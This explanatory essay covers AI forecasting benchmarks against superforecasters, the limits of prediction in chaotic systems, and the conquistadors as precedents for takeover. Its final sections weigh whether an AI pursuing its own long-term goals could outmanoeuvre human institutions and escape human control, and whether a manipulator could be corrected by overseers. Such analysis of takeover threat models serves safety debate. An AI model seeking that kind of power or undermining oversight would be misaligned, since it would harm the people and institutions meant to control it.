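The superforecasters passed the persistence test, with about 70% of them keeping their status from one year to the next. Across all the forecasters, accuracy in one year correlated at 0.65 with accuracy in the next, while the similar figure for online poker players was at most 0.10. *Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions* (2015) reports that the superforecasters stayed highly accurate two years in a row, despite the expected regression to the mean.

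Part of this persistence probably came from better working conditions. If accuracy followed a bell curve, a correlation of 0.65 would keep only about 27% of the top 2% in that group the following year, far fewer than 70%. But the superforecasters spent that year in elite teams, whose members were more likely than others to share news and question one another, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Superforecasters*. Teams in the tournament were 23% more accurate than individuals on average.

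People can learn some of this skill quickly. The project gave a randomly chosen group about an hour of training in probability, base rates and common biases, and the trained forecasters were more accurate in all four years. They also made more forecasts per question, so the training may have worked partly by making them try harder, though AI Impacts thinks it had a direct effect too. When forecasters tagged their explanations with the principles they had used, only comparing the case with similar past cases was clearly associated with accuracy. Simple statistical models do this mechanically, and Mellers, Stone and colleagues (2015) note in *The psychology of intelligence analysis* that such models often beat intuition at tasks such as graduate admissions and predicting parole violations.

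Intelligence also helped, as did political knowledge, open-mindedness and time spent thinking. In a later tournament about risks to humanity, specialist knowledge gave no clear advantage over general forecasting skill. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that superforecasters and subject experts did about equally well on 38 questions that resolved by mid-2025.

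### AI on ForecastBench

The same institute, whose president is Tetlock, runs ForecastBench, the main comparison between AI systems and superforecasters. Its questions are all about events that haven't happened yet, so the answers can't be in a model's training data. Half are "dataset" questions, which software generates from sources such as share prices and records of armed conflict. The other half are "market" questions, taken from forecasting sites such as Metaculus and Polymarket.

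In 2025, people disagreed about when AI would match the best human forecasters. *How well can large language models predict the future?* (Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger) quotes the statistician Nate Silver, who expected it to take 10 to 15 years, and the economist Tyler Cowen, who expected one or two. By January 2026, the best models trailed superforecasters by 0.017 Brier points, about a year of improvement at the models' recent rate. *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* (Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds) projects that AI will catch up in November 2026, with a 95% interval from January 2026 to November 2027.

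It happened sooner than that central estimate. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The best was from Cassi AI. If Cassi's system and the superforecasters were equally accurate, luck would produce a gap at least as large as the one observed about 41% of the time. For the entries from xAI and Google DeepMind, the figure was 14% to 16%, so the evidence that they have caught up is weaker. Cassi's system also ranked above the superforecasters on market questions, which no AI had done before.

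Cassi's system breaks each question into smaller ones, searches for recent news, and combines forecasts from several language models. In the version described in January, a model reviewed the combined forecast if it differed a lot from the market price, and could adjust it. xAI's much simpler entry averaged eight forecasts from one model with search tools.

ForecastBench now reports results on a scale where constant 50% forecasts score 50 and perfect foresight scores 100. In autumn 2026, Harford found superforecasters at 68.9, the best specialised AI at 68.8, ordinary people at 62.8 and standard language models just over 61. Harford considers 68.9 much better than guessing but far from perfect foresight. It corresponds to a Brier score of about 0.097.

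### AI on Metaculus

The forecasting site Metaculus runs a contest in which ten professional forecasters and a team of ten bots answer the same questions in the same season. It hides the professionals' answers from the bots. It also picks the bot team using other questions, so luck on the contest questions can't earn a bot a place on the team. A score of zero means the teams did equally well.

| Season | Bot team's score against the professionals | Statistically clear win for the professionals |
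|---|---|---|
| Third quarter 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| Fourth quarter 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| First quarter 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| Second quarter 2025 | −20.0 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.3 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.3 | No |

The bots showed no clear progress for a year and then almost closed the gap with professional forecasters. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that the professionals' remaining lead is far too small to distinguish from luck. The two groups may still not be tied. For spring, Metaculus reports a 95% interval of −4.9 to +2.4 for the bots' score, based on 99 shared questions.

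The best individual forecasters were still human. In spring, nine of the ten professionals scored higher than every bot, and in summer four did. Combining a few good bots improves on the best one alone because some of their separate errors cancel. The best bot scored −4.5 in spring, while teams of two to ten scored around −2 or slightly better. Adding weak bots lowers a team's score, and a team of all 274 summer entrants scored −12.1.

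Another Metaculus contest, the Metaculus Cup, ranks people and bots together on about fifty questions a season. In spring 2026, humans took the top two places and a bot from the start-up Preseen came third. On 20 August, with the summer cup still running, a bot led and bots held five of the top ten places. De Neufville, who has been working with Preseen, nevertheless describes these results as closer to exhibition matches than stringent tests.

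### Objections to the parity claim

The superforecasters in ForecastBench made their forecasts in July 2024, and the AI systems have since answered entirely different questions. The institute adjusts for the difficulty of the questions, but warns that this extrapolation "grows less reliable over time". It planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026, but had not published the results by early December.

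Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objects in *Not So Fast* that the 2024 forecasters worked largely alone and hardly updated their answers. Superforecasters normally discuss questions in teams and revise their forecasts as news arrives. Given how much teamwork helped in the IARPA tournament, a team of superforecasters would probably have been harder to beat. Metaculus's comparison avoids the problem of old forecasts because its professionals answer new questions every season.

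Looking things up also helps with many of the questions. A computer can check thousands of old share prices or temperature readings more easily than a person can, and Good Judgment says that even some market questions are like this, such as whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record. This makes ForecastBench a weaker test of judgement about unusual political events. But de Neufville has come to think that people often use judgement in place of analysis that would take them too long. Preseen's system, for example, read Ethiopian election results in Amharic to answer one question.

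Repeated entries also raise the chance that some AI will pass the human score by luck. A forecaster quoted in Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* expected this to happen eventually, given enough attempts. Suppose 20 systems are all slightly worse than the superforecasters, and each has a 10% chance of ranking above them through luck. If their luck were independent, there would be an 88% chance that at least one did so. The actual chance would be lower because the systems share some of their luck. Cassi's record elsewhere also makes pure luck unlikely. Its bot finished sixth of 173 in Metaculus's spring tournament and was fourth in the summer cup on 20 August.

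The institute had already acknowledged some of these problems in July, when it wrote that the rankings could shift as more questions resolved. It added that many of the confidence intervals overlapped so much that the results were more consistent with parity than with an AI lead.

### Whether anyone beat the market price

ForecastBench gives its entrants the current market price for each market question, and that price is already a good forecast. In August 2026, *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) tested whether 527 entrants had improved on it. Of these, 442 did clearly worse, and none did clearly better after a correction for the number of tests.

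About 90 of the entrants could plausibly have had no real advantage or disadvantage. If so, roughly two should pass an ordinary significance test by chance, which matches the number that passed, Cassi's system and the superforecasters.

Dominus argues that the superforecasters and Cassi should be tested without the correction, because other people had singled them out beforehand. This is reasonable for the superforecasters, who were in the benchmark because of their earlier records. It is less convincing for Cassi, because the institute had singled out its system for scoring well on many of the same questions. On the 57 market questions that have resolved, the superforecasters had a Brier score of 0.083, compared with 0.100 for the market. Without the correction, a gap this large would be unlikely if the superforecasters had no true edge (p = 0.017).

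The market prices also account for much of what the weaker systems achieved. ForecastBench's own baseline models scored 51.5 on market questions without the prices, barely better than always answering 50%. Giving them the prices raised their score to 68.1, still below the 70.9 they would have scored by submitting the price unchanged.

This doesn't contradict the institute's finding, because a system can match the superforecasters without beating the market. A market price, like a share price, combines what many people know, so even a very good forecaster may add little to it. Harford reports that AI systems have also predicted interest-rate decisions about as well as the market, but no better.

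Some AI systems seem to beat prediction markets when they can choose their bets. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (2026), the blogger Scott Alexander describes a founder whose AI turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on Kalshi, a betting exchange for world events. Unlike entrants in ForecastBench, which have to answer every question, this AI could look for the few that were mispriced. With fair bets and no edge, the chance of turning $35 into $2 million is at most 1 in 57,000. Unlucky founders are less likely to tell their stories, but there would have to be a great many of them for luck to be a good explanation. The founder did not expect to repeat the result, because his AI had already made the easy profits and rivals with similar AIs were arriving.

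### Forecasting the effects of an action

A strategist needs to know what will happen if they do one thing rather than another. Alexander (2026) writes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI forecasters now equal or beat top humans on ordinary questions, but that their skill at conditional questions like these is much less certain. When the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year earlier, they did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. The experts Alexander consulted thought AI forecasters were still behind top superforecasters on conditional questions.

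Even an accurate conditional forecast can mislead a strategist. Suppose an opposition party usually wins elections during recessions, and recessions often last into the following year. A forecaster would be right to say that a weak economy is more likely if the opposition wins. But a voter who concluded from this that the opposition would harm the economy would be mistaking an effect of the weak economy for its cause.

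Nobody can replay an election with a different winner, so researchers at the institute are turning to *Freeciv*, a computer game about building civilisations. They can load a saved game, change one decision, and play on from there many times to see what difference it makes. This should show how much less accurate AI systems are at causal forecasts than at ordinary ones, although the real world is harder to predict than the game.

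Past records can also be a poor guide when the world changes quickly. Alexander says that top forecasters, human and AI, have underestimated AI progress every year. In summer 2026, they gave a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Problem, one of seven famous problems in mathematics, by the end of the year, and it did. Erring in the same direction every year is much stronger evidence of a real weakness than this single miss, which proves little because 5% events happen one time in twenty.

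AI makes forecasts much cheaper and faster, even if it doesn't make them more accurate. Alexander spent five minutes and $8 to get an AI forecast on whether colds would become half as common by 2040, while a team of superforecasters might take weeks and cost tens of thousands of dollars. A strategist could use such a system to compare hundreds of plans, provided that it can predict well enough what would happen under each one.

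### The horizon that intelligence cannot remove

In chaotic systems, small errors grow so fast that no forecaster can predict them far ahead. In *Superintelligence is not omniscience*, Jeffrey Heninger and Aysja Johnson of AI Impacts use the weather as their main example. Simulations of the atmosphere work well for a few days, but after about ten days they are less accurate than a guess based on the usual weather for the place.

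If errors keep doubling at a steady rate, the forecasting horizon is:

horizon = doubling time × log₂(largest tolerable error ÷ initial error)

If errors double every day, an error grows about 1,000-fold (2¹⁰) in ten days. A forecaster who measures the starting conditions a thousand times more accurately therefore gains only about ten more days. Gaining another ten takes another thousandfold improvement, or a millionfold in total. Better reasoning can help a forecaster get the most from the measurements, but it can't supply precision that the measurements lack.

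Measurements can't improve forever. Quantum physics makes some uncertainty unavoidable at the scale of atoms, and Heninger and Johnson argue that chaos can amplify it to visible scales surprisingly quickly. They accept that forecasters can often still predict averages, as climate scientists do even though they can't say whether it will rain on a given day next year. But in more complicated chaotic systems, even the averages change unpredictably.

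There is no agreed estimate of how quickly forecast errors double in world politics, and parts of it may not be chaotic. Forecasters can predict the size of a country's working-age population ten years ahead fairly well, but not the date of its next coup. AI Impacts concludes from the forecasting research that geopolitical events are somewhat predictable up to two years ahead and much harder to predict at five, ten or twenty. Barak and Edelman's case against an AI takeover relies on a similar limit to how far ahead events can be predicted.

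### How close people are to the limit

Heninger and Johnson distinguish two reasons why even a superintelligence might do little better than humans at a task. The task can be so easy that people already do it almost perfectly, like tic-tac-toe, or so hard that nobody can do it well. They argue that some kinds of prediction are hard in this way.

One commenter on the essay replies that a limit on prediction doesn't imply that humans are anywhere near it. The commenter imagines an AI that does the work of ten trillion unusually smart people, each thinking at 100 times human speed. This AI still couldn't predict everything, but it would be far more capable than humanity is now.

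The IARPA tournament supports this reply for ordinary forecasters. Superforecasters looking 300 days ahead were more accurate than regular forecasters looking 100 days ahead. Both groups had access to the same public news, so the regular forecasters were losing accuracy for reasons other than chaos. It is less clear whether superforecasters are close to the limit, as Narayanan and Kapoor believe. Alexander generally disagrees with them but has found no decisive refutation of this view. He thinks the next two years will be a good test, because AI scores will either level off near those of the best humans or keep rising.

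So far the scores fit both views. AI systems, superforecasters and market prices are similarly accurate, as they would be if all were close to a hard limit. But AI systems that consult prices and human forecasts tend to score about as well as their sources, whatever the limit is. Stratego champions were also closely matched until Ataraxos beat the most successful of them, so similar scores at the top are weak evidence that nobody can do better.

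### Adapting to events and shaping them

Another commenter on the essay points out that people deal with the weather mainly by preparing for whatever comes, and only partly by predicting it. Suppose there is a 30% chance that a strike will close a company's usual port, which would cost the company $10 million if it were unprepared. Without preparation, it would lose $3 million on average. With perfect foresight, it would book space at a second port for $1 million only when a strike was coming, at an average cost of $0.3 million.

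Now suppose a company can't predict strikes at all, but pays $0.5 million a year for the right to use the second port at short notice, plus the same $1 million if it uses the port. Its average cost is $0.8 million, so flexibility alone saves it $2.2 million, compared with the $2.7 million that perfect foresight would save.

An agent can also influence events so that it has less to predict. The philosopher Carissa Véliz, whom Harford quotes, says that the only way to be certain where a person will be tomorrow is to make them be there. For example, a central bank that announces an interest rate for next month can predict that rate better than any outside forecaster.

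Even in a chaotic system, an agent often doesn't need to see far ahead if it can intervene. If errors double daily, they grow about a thousandfold over a ten-day plan, but they only double between corrections if the agent checks and corrects its course every day. A commenter explains that expert pinball players do something similar by keeping the ball where they can still control it and away from the parts of the table where its path becomes chaotic.

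This kind of control requires continuous access and enough influence to make each correction work. If the agent loses contact, errors start to grow again. Other people may also be correcting the system towards their own goals, and a commenter argues that people who can react faster than an intruder may cancel its influence even if they are much less intelligent. A ministry that reviews its policy every morning could undo a manipulator's work from the day before if it notices the change.

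## The conquistadors and luck in war

In war, an agent may not survive to correct its first serious mistake. Even so, three small European forces won startling victories in the early sixteenth century. Hernán Cortés and Francisco Pizarro brought down the Aztec and Inca empires, and Afonso de Albuquerque seized ports that controlled much of the Indian Ocean's trade. In *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover*, Daniel Kokotajlo (2020) argues that a small group can take over a large region with only a modest edge in technology, experience and cunning.

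### Three small forces

Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannons. The Aztec Empire had several million people, and more than 200,000 of them lived in its island capital, Tenochtitlan. On the way, Cortés fought some peoples and allied with others who resented Aztec rule. Once inside the city, he took the emperor, Moctezuma, hostage and ruled through him. In 1520 he had to leave the capital to face a Spanish force twice the size of his own, which had come to arrest him because his expedition was illegal. He beat it in a surprise attack and added the survivors to his army. Soon afterwards, an uprising drove him out of Tenochtitlan with heavy losses. He returned in 1521 with about 1,000 Spaniards and a huge army of allies, and took the city.

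Pizarro invaded the Inca Empire in 1532 with 168 men. The emperor, Atahualpa, had just won a civil war and agreed to meet him. Pizarro ambushed the emperor's retinue and took him hostage. According to Fourie's *How did 168 Spanish Conquistadores Capture an Empire?*, he then collected a ransom worth roughly half a billion of today's dollars and had Atahualpa executed. The Spaniards went on to rule through puppet emperors. One of them, Manco Inca, rebelled in 1536 and besieged Cusco. Lakeman's *Conquest of the Incas* (2025) puts his army at up to 200,000 and the defenders at 196 Spaniards and about 500 Indigenous allies. The defenders held out for nine months until the siege ended. The Spaniards did not kill the last Inca ruler until 1572.

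In 1506, Albuquerque helped the king of Portugal plan to seize the strategic ports of the Indian Ocean and shut out competitors. He usually had about a thousand European soldiers and fought much richer states, some of which had more cannons than he did. He took Goa in 1510 and Malacca in 1511. Kokotajlo dates the plan's completion to 1513, but Albuquerque's assault on Aden failed that year, and without Aden the Portuguese could not close the Red Sea route. Still, The Diplomat's *How Portugal Forged an Empire in Asia* (2019) describes Portugal as the dominant power in the region by his death in 1515.

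### The case for a modest edge

Kokotajlo was responding to the view that nobody can take over the world without more power than everyone else combined. All three commanders had a tiny share of the world's resources and had to learn much of the local politics as they went. They also quarrelled with their own side, and Pizarro's men fought a civil war against other conquistadors in the middle of the conquest.

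Kokotajlo thinks technology explains only part of the conquistadors' success. Steel armour, horses and guns were new to the Aztecs and Incas, but armoured men could still be killed and gunpowder ran short. He imagines Cortés giving all his equipment to 500 local warriors, training them to use it, and leaving. Kokotajlo doubts that they would have conquered Mexico, even though they would have known the country far better than Cortés did.

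He also doubts that one corner of Europe produced so many exceptional commanders at once, and attributes their success to experience. Spaniards had already conquered the Canary Islands, and the Portuguese had spent a century seizing ports and building forts along the African coast. The Aztecs and Incas had never dealt with such invaders and misjudged what they would dare to do.

But besides lacking experience, the 500 local warriors could not have claimed to speak for a powerful king overseas, which Kokotajlo accepts may have been crucial in getting Cortés and Pizarro an audience. They would also have received no reinforcements by ship. The thought experiment shows that equipment was not enough, but it doesn't show that cunning was what the warriors lacked.

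Kokotajlo adds that if the conquistadors had no advantage in cunning, his conclusion is even stronger, because they won without it. That follows only if they won because of something another small group could also count on, unlike luck or disease.

### Disease and civil war

Critics of the essay, including Matthew Barnett, replied that disease was the main reason the Spanish won. People in the Americas had no immunity to smallpox and other European diseases, and Barnett cited an estimate that 60% to 90% of the Incas had died. Lakeman estimates that the epidemic before Pizarro's arrival killed around 200,000 people, or 2% to 2.5% of an empire of 8 to 10 million. The Incas had no writing, so the true figure is very uncertain, and the higher estimates may include later epidemics.

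Two of the deaths in the epidemic probably mattered more than the total. The emperor Huayna Capac and his chosen heir both died, and two other sons then fought for the throne for four years. A war of succession might have happened without the disease. In World History Encyclopedia's *The Last Days of the Incas (Kim MacQuarrie)*, MacQuarrie says that an Inca emperor's death more often than not set off a contest among his sons. But Pizarro could not have known that he would arrive within a month or two of the end of such a war. He had tried to reach the Incas in 1524 and 1526, and had turned back the first time because of poor planning and bad weather. If the 1524 voyage had gone well, he might have met a united empire under an experienced ruler.

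In Mexico, smallpox came too late to explain how Cortés got into the capital or won his first allies. It spread before the final siege and killed both Aztecs and Cortés's Indigenous allies, but few Spaniards.

Kokotajlo's main reply to Barnett was that if a small force conquers a region 10,000 times its size after disease has destroyed 90% of the region's strength, it has still beaten an opponent 1,000 times its size. Barnett answered that strength does not fall in proportion to population, because a society that loses 90% of its people also loses its chain of command and may hardly be able to fight.

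Kokotajlo then limited his claim to "times of chaos & disruption", but withdrew the caveat after reading three long history books on the subject. The caveat still seems right for Peru, because Pizarro took advantage of both the civil war and the resentments it left behind. Before withdrawing it, Kokotajlo had a better defence, that the caveat weakens his argument only slightly. Civil wars and rebellions are common, so an invader who can wait will often get the chance to exploit one.

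### Allies, horses and ships

Many historians now reject the question of how so few Spaniards beat so many people. Dyck's (2024) review of eight books on the conquests, *Exorcising the Ghosts of Prescott from Conquest Historiography*, calls the question misleading because it leaves out the Indigenous people who fought alongside the Spaniards. In *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest*, as summarised by Publishers Weekly, the historian Matthew Restall argues that the conquest was in many ways a civil war between Indigenous peoples.

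Kokotajlo's figures for the final siege of Tenochtitlan support this view. He estimates that Cortés had 80,000 to 200,000 allied warriors and the Aztecs had 80,000 to 300,000, so the two sides may have been about equal in size. Spaniards made up at most about 1% of Cortés's army.

The allies had plans of their own, so recruiting that many of them may not have required great diplomatic skill. According to Dyck, the historian Stefan Rinke argues that groups such as the Tlaxcalans joined the Spaniards because the Spaniards were useful to them, and describes the fall of the city as the culmination of a larger Mesoamerican war. On this account, the Tlaxcalans' strategy against their old enemy worked, and the remaining question is how the Spaniards came to dominate their allies afterwards. Part of the answer is that more Spaniards kept arriving by ship while epidemics continued to kill Indigenous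 people.

In open battle, the Spaniards won too often for luck to explain it well. Lakeman reports that they lost fewer than ten men in the siege of Cusco, while thousands of Incas died. Inca commanders tried pits, barricades and weighted cords that tripped horses, but found no lasting defense against cavalry on flat ground. This suggests that Kokotajlo underrates Spanish technology, at least on the battlefield.

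The Incas did better when they chose the ground. During the siege, the general Quizo Yupanqui trapped Spanish relief columns in mountain passes and rolled boulders onto them. His forces killed or captured about 200 Spaniards, more than Pizarro had brought in 1532. So the Incas could learn to beat the Spaniards, but by then the invaders held the main cities and could replace their losses by sea.

Albuquerque's victories are useful evidence because neither plague nor civil war helped him. But he wanted ports rather than whole empires, and he had chosen a good place to seek them. The historian John Darwin's *After Tamerlane* describes India's Malabar coast, whose petty rulers depended on trade, as perfect for the purpose. The Portuguese also had a clear advantage at sea. Macmillan's *A Portuguese Empire of Commerce* explains that most merchant ships in the Indian Ocean carried few weapons, and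 that no major power had been able to dominate the sea lanes since China withdrew its fleet early in the fifteenth century.

Steady support from home is a safer explanation for Portuguese success in the Indian Ocean than the lateen, a triangular sail that some readers of Kokotajlo's essay credited. Macmillan's *The Portuguese in Africa and Asia* counts more than 900 ships that sailed from Portugal to the Indian Ocean between 1500 and 1635, or about seven a year. Albuquerque commanded a state's long campaign, while Cortés and Pizarro led something closer to private ventures. The lateen let Portuguese ships travel against the monsoon winds, but Macmillan's *Technology and the Rise of Exploration* traces the sail to the Indian Ocean, so local sailors probably had it too.

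### The expeditions that failed

Kokotajlo expected critics to accuse him of survivorship bias. He replies that three such conquerors from one small region and period can't be a coincidence. He also says he had never heard of Albuquerque when he began the essay. He predicted from the first two cases that a third would exist, and then found it. This is some evidence for his view, but he was looking for a success, and a search for failures would have found those too.

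| Leader and year | Destination | Approximate size | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cortés, 1519 | Aztec Empire | 500 | Conquered it |
| Pizarro, 1524 | South from Panama | 84 | Turned back |
| Pizarro, 1526 | South from Panama | 160 | Found an Inca city, then went home |
| Ayllón, 1526 | Atlantic coast of North America | 600 | Leader and most colonists died |
| Narváez, 1527 | Florida | 500–600 | Nearly all lost |
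| Pizarro, 1532 | Inca Empire | 168 | Conquered it |
| De Soto, 1539 | Florida and the interior | Over 600 | Leader died, no conquest |
| Coronado, 1540 | North from Mexico | 400, plus over 1,000 Indigenous allies | Found no riches and returned |

Only two of these eight expeditions conquered an empire. If they were independent attempts at the same task, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 65%. The list is also incomplete, and the missing expeditions are more likely to be failures, because people forget failures sooner.

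Pánfilo de Narváez, who led the force that Cortés defeated in 1520, is an unusually good comparison. His men had the same kinds of weapons as Cortés's and outnumbered them two to one, so neither technology nor disease can explain that result. Seven years later he set out for Florida. CNM's *The Conquest of Tenochtitlàn* says his expedition was shipwrecked and most of its members were lost. Garrido Palacios (2024), in *He was shipwrecked in Texas in 1528*, describes four survivors who walked into northern Mexico in 1536. Two defeats are a small sample, but they suggest that the choice of commander mattered.

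Hernando de Soto's failure is harder for Kokotajlo's theory to explain. De Soto had served with Pizarro in Peru and come home with enough treasure to be one of the richest men in Spain, according to American Heritage. Macmillan's *Spanish Adventurers Head North* reports that he took more than 600 people to Florida in 1539, over three times as many as Pizarro had led into Peru. He had the weapons and the right experience, but he died by the Mississippi three years later without conquering anything.

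De Soto tried Pizarro's method of taking rulers hostage, but no chief he captured could give orders to millions of people. The region also had no imperial capital to seize, and no road network or state storehouses like those of the Incas. Pizarro could take over a system that people already obeyed. This supports Kokotajlo's reply that the Aztec and Inca empires were the two largest in the Americas, so the conquistadors conquered both of the big targets they attempted. It also means that their method worked only on certain kinds of society.

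Cortés did not repeat his success. In 1524 he marched to Honduras to punish a rebellious lieutenant, lost many of his men along the way, and returned to find that rivals had taken over the government in Mexico City. A colony he founded in Baja California in 1535 soon failed. If his first campaign had combined skill with exceptional luck, regression to the mean would make weaker results likely afterward, though his later targets also offered much less to win.

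### How much two or three successes can show

If the two attacks on great empires were independent and each had only a 22% chance of success, both would still succeed about one time in twenty. So two victories in two attempts are good evidence that the chance of success was not tiny, but they don't show that it was better than even. If Albuquerque's campaign counts as a third independent success, each attack would need only a 37% chance for all three to succeed about one time in twenty.

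Pizarro's attempt was not independent of Cortés's. World History Encyclopedia's *Pizarro & the Fall of the Inca Empire* says that Pizarro and his partner hoped to find treasures like those other Spaniards had found in Mexico, and Lakeman describes Cortés's campaign as Pizarro's playbook. If each man had a 10% chance of success on his own, two independent attempts would both succeed 1% of the time. If Pizarro's chance rose to 50% because he could copy a method that had worked, both would succeed 5% of the time. Two victories are then much less surprising, and most of the luck was in the first one.

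Pizarro's success in copying Cortés is also some of the best evidence for skill. A method that works for a second commander, in a different country and against different people, is unlikely to have worked the first time by luck alone.

The clustering of conquests that impresses Kokotajlo is evidence of a common cause, since pure luck would have scattered them across history. But we can't tell from it which cause. Spaniards of that period shared experience, but also horses, steel, immunity to smallpox and ships that could cross an ocean. Dyck reports that Rinke calls Cortés a "typical representative" of the minor nobles who sought their fortunes in the Americas. If he was typical, shared advantages and luck explain more of his success than personal genius does.

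In the discussion after his essay, Kokotajlo admitted to a vague worry that the conquistadors had all simply been lucky. He didn't find this plausible, but said they do seem lucky in the stories. Skill and luck could both have contributed, as with fund managers' winning streaks. Suppose a conquest requires surviving six crises in a row. An excellent commander with a 90% chance of surviving each crisis gets through all six 53% of the time, while an ordinary commander with a 60% chance does so 5% of the time. If there are ten ordinary commanders for every excellent one, nearly half of the successful conquerors will be ordinary commanders.

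### Betts on whether strategy is an illusion

Commanders who fight many battles leave better evidence. Napoleon commanded in about 80 battles and lost perhaps ten, according to Lakeman. If each had been a coin toss, the chance of a record that good would be less than one in 600 billion. French armies may have been better than their opponents, but Lakeman notes that Napoleon's marshals did worse when they commanded similar armies independently. This is strong evidence that Napoleon was skilled at winning battles. He still died a prisoner on Saint Helena, so winning battles must be a different task from achieving the war's aims.

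The political scientist Richard Betts addresses that second task in *Is Strategy an Illusion?* (2000), which defines strategy as "a plan for using military means to achieve political ends" and answers ten critiques of the idea that it can work.

One critique is that people mistake luck for genius. Leaders can find a plausible argument for almost any plan, and nobody can prove the argument wrong until the plan is tried. Afterwards, observers who know the result call the winner's gamble brilliant and the loser's reckless. Winston Churchill's decision to fight on in 1940 shows how hard it is to separate luck from genius. He hoped that bombing, blockade and revolts in occupied Europe would wear Germany down. These were not enough on their own, and Britain was on the winning side largely because Germany attacked the Soviet Union and declared war on the United States. Refusing to negotiate may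 still have been the right decision, but the victory doesn't prove that Churchill's reasoning was sound.

Another critique is that war is too complex for plans to control. Small accidents can have large effects, and the enemy is trying to make the plan fail. Betts accepts that such disorder is common in war but denies that it is universal. For example, a much stronger army attacking across open desert can be fairly confident of winning the battle, even if nobody can predict what will happen to the country afterwards.

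Other critiques concern the people who make and carry out the plan. Leaders see what they expect to see. People from another culture may interpret a threat meant to make them back down differently than intended. Armies also tend to replace the political goal with something they know how to do or count, as American forces in Vietnam did when they measured progress by counting enemy dead. Elected governments often compromise between two strategies when either alone might have worked better.

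These problems compound because every step of a strategy has to succeed. The orders have to reach the troops, the troops have to win, the enemy has to react as expected, and the result has to achieve the political aim. If each of these four steps has an 80% chance of success, the whole plan works only 41% of the time.

Betts concludes that the prospects for carrying out any particular strategy successfully are "weak at best", but he still defends strategy and describes conditions in which it can work. He argues that without a strategy, a government has no reason to think that killing in war will achieve anything, and so cannot justify it. Since plans often fail, he favours simple ones that can survive some errors, and thinks governments should use force less readily.

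A ruler can tolerate strategies that usually fail if someone else pays for them. The Spanish Crown gave Pizarro a licence to conquer Peru but left him to raise the money, and many of his men bought their equipment on credit. The king therefore lost little when such an expedition failed, but received a share of an empire's treasure when one succeeded.

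## Whether an AI could reliably outmanoeuvre human institutions

Kokotajlo takes the conquistadors as evidence that an agent with a modest edge can take over a much stronger society. Barak and Edelman doubt that an AI would have much of an edge over people in the planning a takeover requires. They expect AI to surpass people at software engineering, hacking, marketing and parts of scientific research, and they accept that people will use it to do harm. But they dispute the scenario they call loss of control, in which AI systems pursue long-term goals of their own and become powerful enough to destroy much or all of humanity.

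### Planning for next week and for the next decade

The argument starts by distinguishing goals by how far ahead an agent has to plan. Picking shares to maximise next week's return is a short-term goal. Designing a bridge is also short-term, because engineers can test whether the design will carry its load before anyone builds it. Long-term goals include maximising a company's value over the next decade and taking over the world, which might require founding many companies and winning political campaigns in several countries.

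Barak and Edelman think intelligence helps less at long horizons. In support, they cite Tetlock's advice that forecasters should work on questions that are too hard for a rule of thumb but not impossible to answer. They think AI will also be most useful at middling horizons.

Long-term strategy is also hard to learn by trial and error. Suppose a learner gets a reward only at the end of a plan, and each step has a 10% chance of leading to a dead end. The learner will complete a 10-step plan 35% of the time but a 50-step plan only 0.5% of the time, so it has almost no successes to learn from. Game-playing programs can get around this by practising from easier positions, as the Generals.io agent did, but a company can't go back and try a different merger.

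A reader of Barak and Edelman's essay objects that engineers and scientists need long-term plans too, while many politicians think mainly about the next election. The mathematician Richard Hamilton, for example, outlined a way to prove the Poincaré conjecture before anyone knew whether it would work, and Grigori Perelman later turned it into a proof. An AI that becomes good at research may therefore also learn some long-range planning.

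People competing against an AI in business or politics could use AI too, unlike a human in a chess match, so Barak and Edelman compare an AI that has its own long-term plans with people who have AI tools for shorter tasks. They imagine a firm with a human chief executive and AI engineers competing against a firm run entirely by AI. They argue that loss of control would happen only if AIs with long-term goals were so much more useful than short-term tools that anyone relying on the tools would fall far behind.

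They doubt this partly because it is easier to check an answer than to find it. Quantum mechanics took humanity thousands of years to discover, but undergraduates can now learn it. An AI adviser could recommend selling a product at a loss and explain that this should raise market share, and a human leader could then check whether it does. An AI chief executive might follow a plan that is too complicated to explain and that benefits the company only if it sticks to the plan for years. They think few boards would trust it that far. But leaders who could check an AI's advice may not do so, since people often accept a single AI recommendation with little thought.

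### What chief executives' test scores show

If leadership depended mainly on processing information quickly, Barak and Edelman would expect leaders to come from the top 0.1% on intelligence tests, about three standard deviations above average. They compare this prediction with the scores of Swedish men on the army's entrance tests.

| Occupation | Average score, in standard deviations above the population | Annual earnings, thousand kronor |
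|---|---|---|
| Chief executives, 10–24 employees | 0.4 | 675 |
| Mayors | 0.6 | 679 |
| Chief executives, 25–249 employees | 0.6 | 1,046 |
| Members of parliament | 0.7 | 802 |
| Chief executives, 250 or more employees | 0.85 | 1,926 |
| Lawyers and judges | 0.9 | 568 |
| Economists | 1.0 | 530 |
| Medical doctors | 1.2 | 640 |

Doctors score higher than the chief executives of large companies but earn a third as much. Barak and Edelman conclude that jobs with long horizons reward this kind of ability less than medicine or law does. They find it implausible that companies paying so much would all choose their chief executives badly, though hiring cleverer ones might improve results.

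In *Are CEOs born leaders?*, Adams, Keloharju and Knüpfer studied army records for 1.3 million Swedish men, about 26,000 of whom ran a company at some point between 2004 and 2010. At 18, the men had taken tests of reasoning, vocabulary, spatial ability and technical understanding. Psychologists had also interviewed them and rated qualities such as persistence, emotional stability and willingness to take responsibility.

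The median chief executive of a large company (one with assets of at least $1.3 billion) scored higher than 83% of men on the cognitive tests and 92% on the interview, and was taller than 74%. Adams and colleagues then combined the three traits, weighting each by how well it predicted who would become a chief executive. The interview rating got 58% of the weight, the cognitive score 31% and height 12%. The median chief executive had a higher combined score than 95% of men. Even so, more than 100 other managers scored above that median for every large-company chief executive. Something else must have set the chief executives apart from these managers, such as ambition, connections, luck or a skill that the army did not measure.

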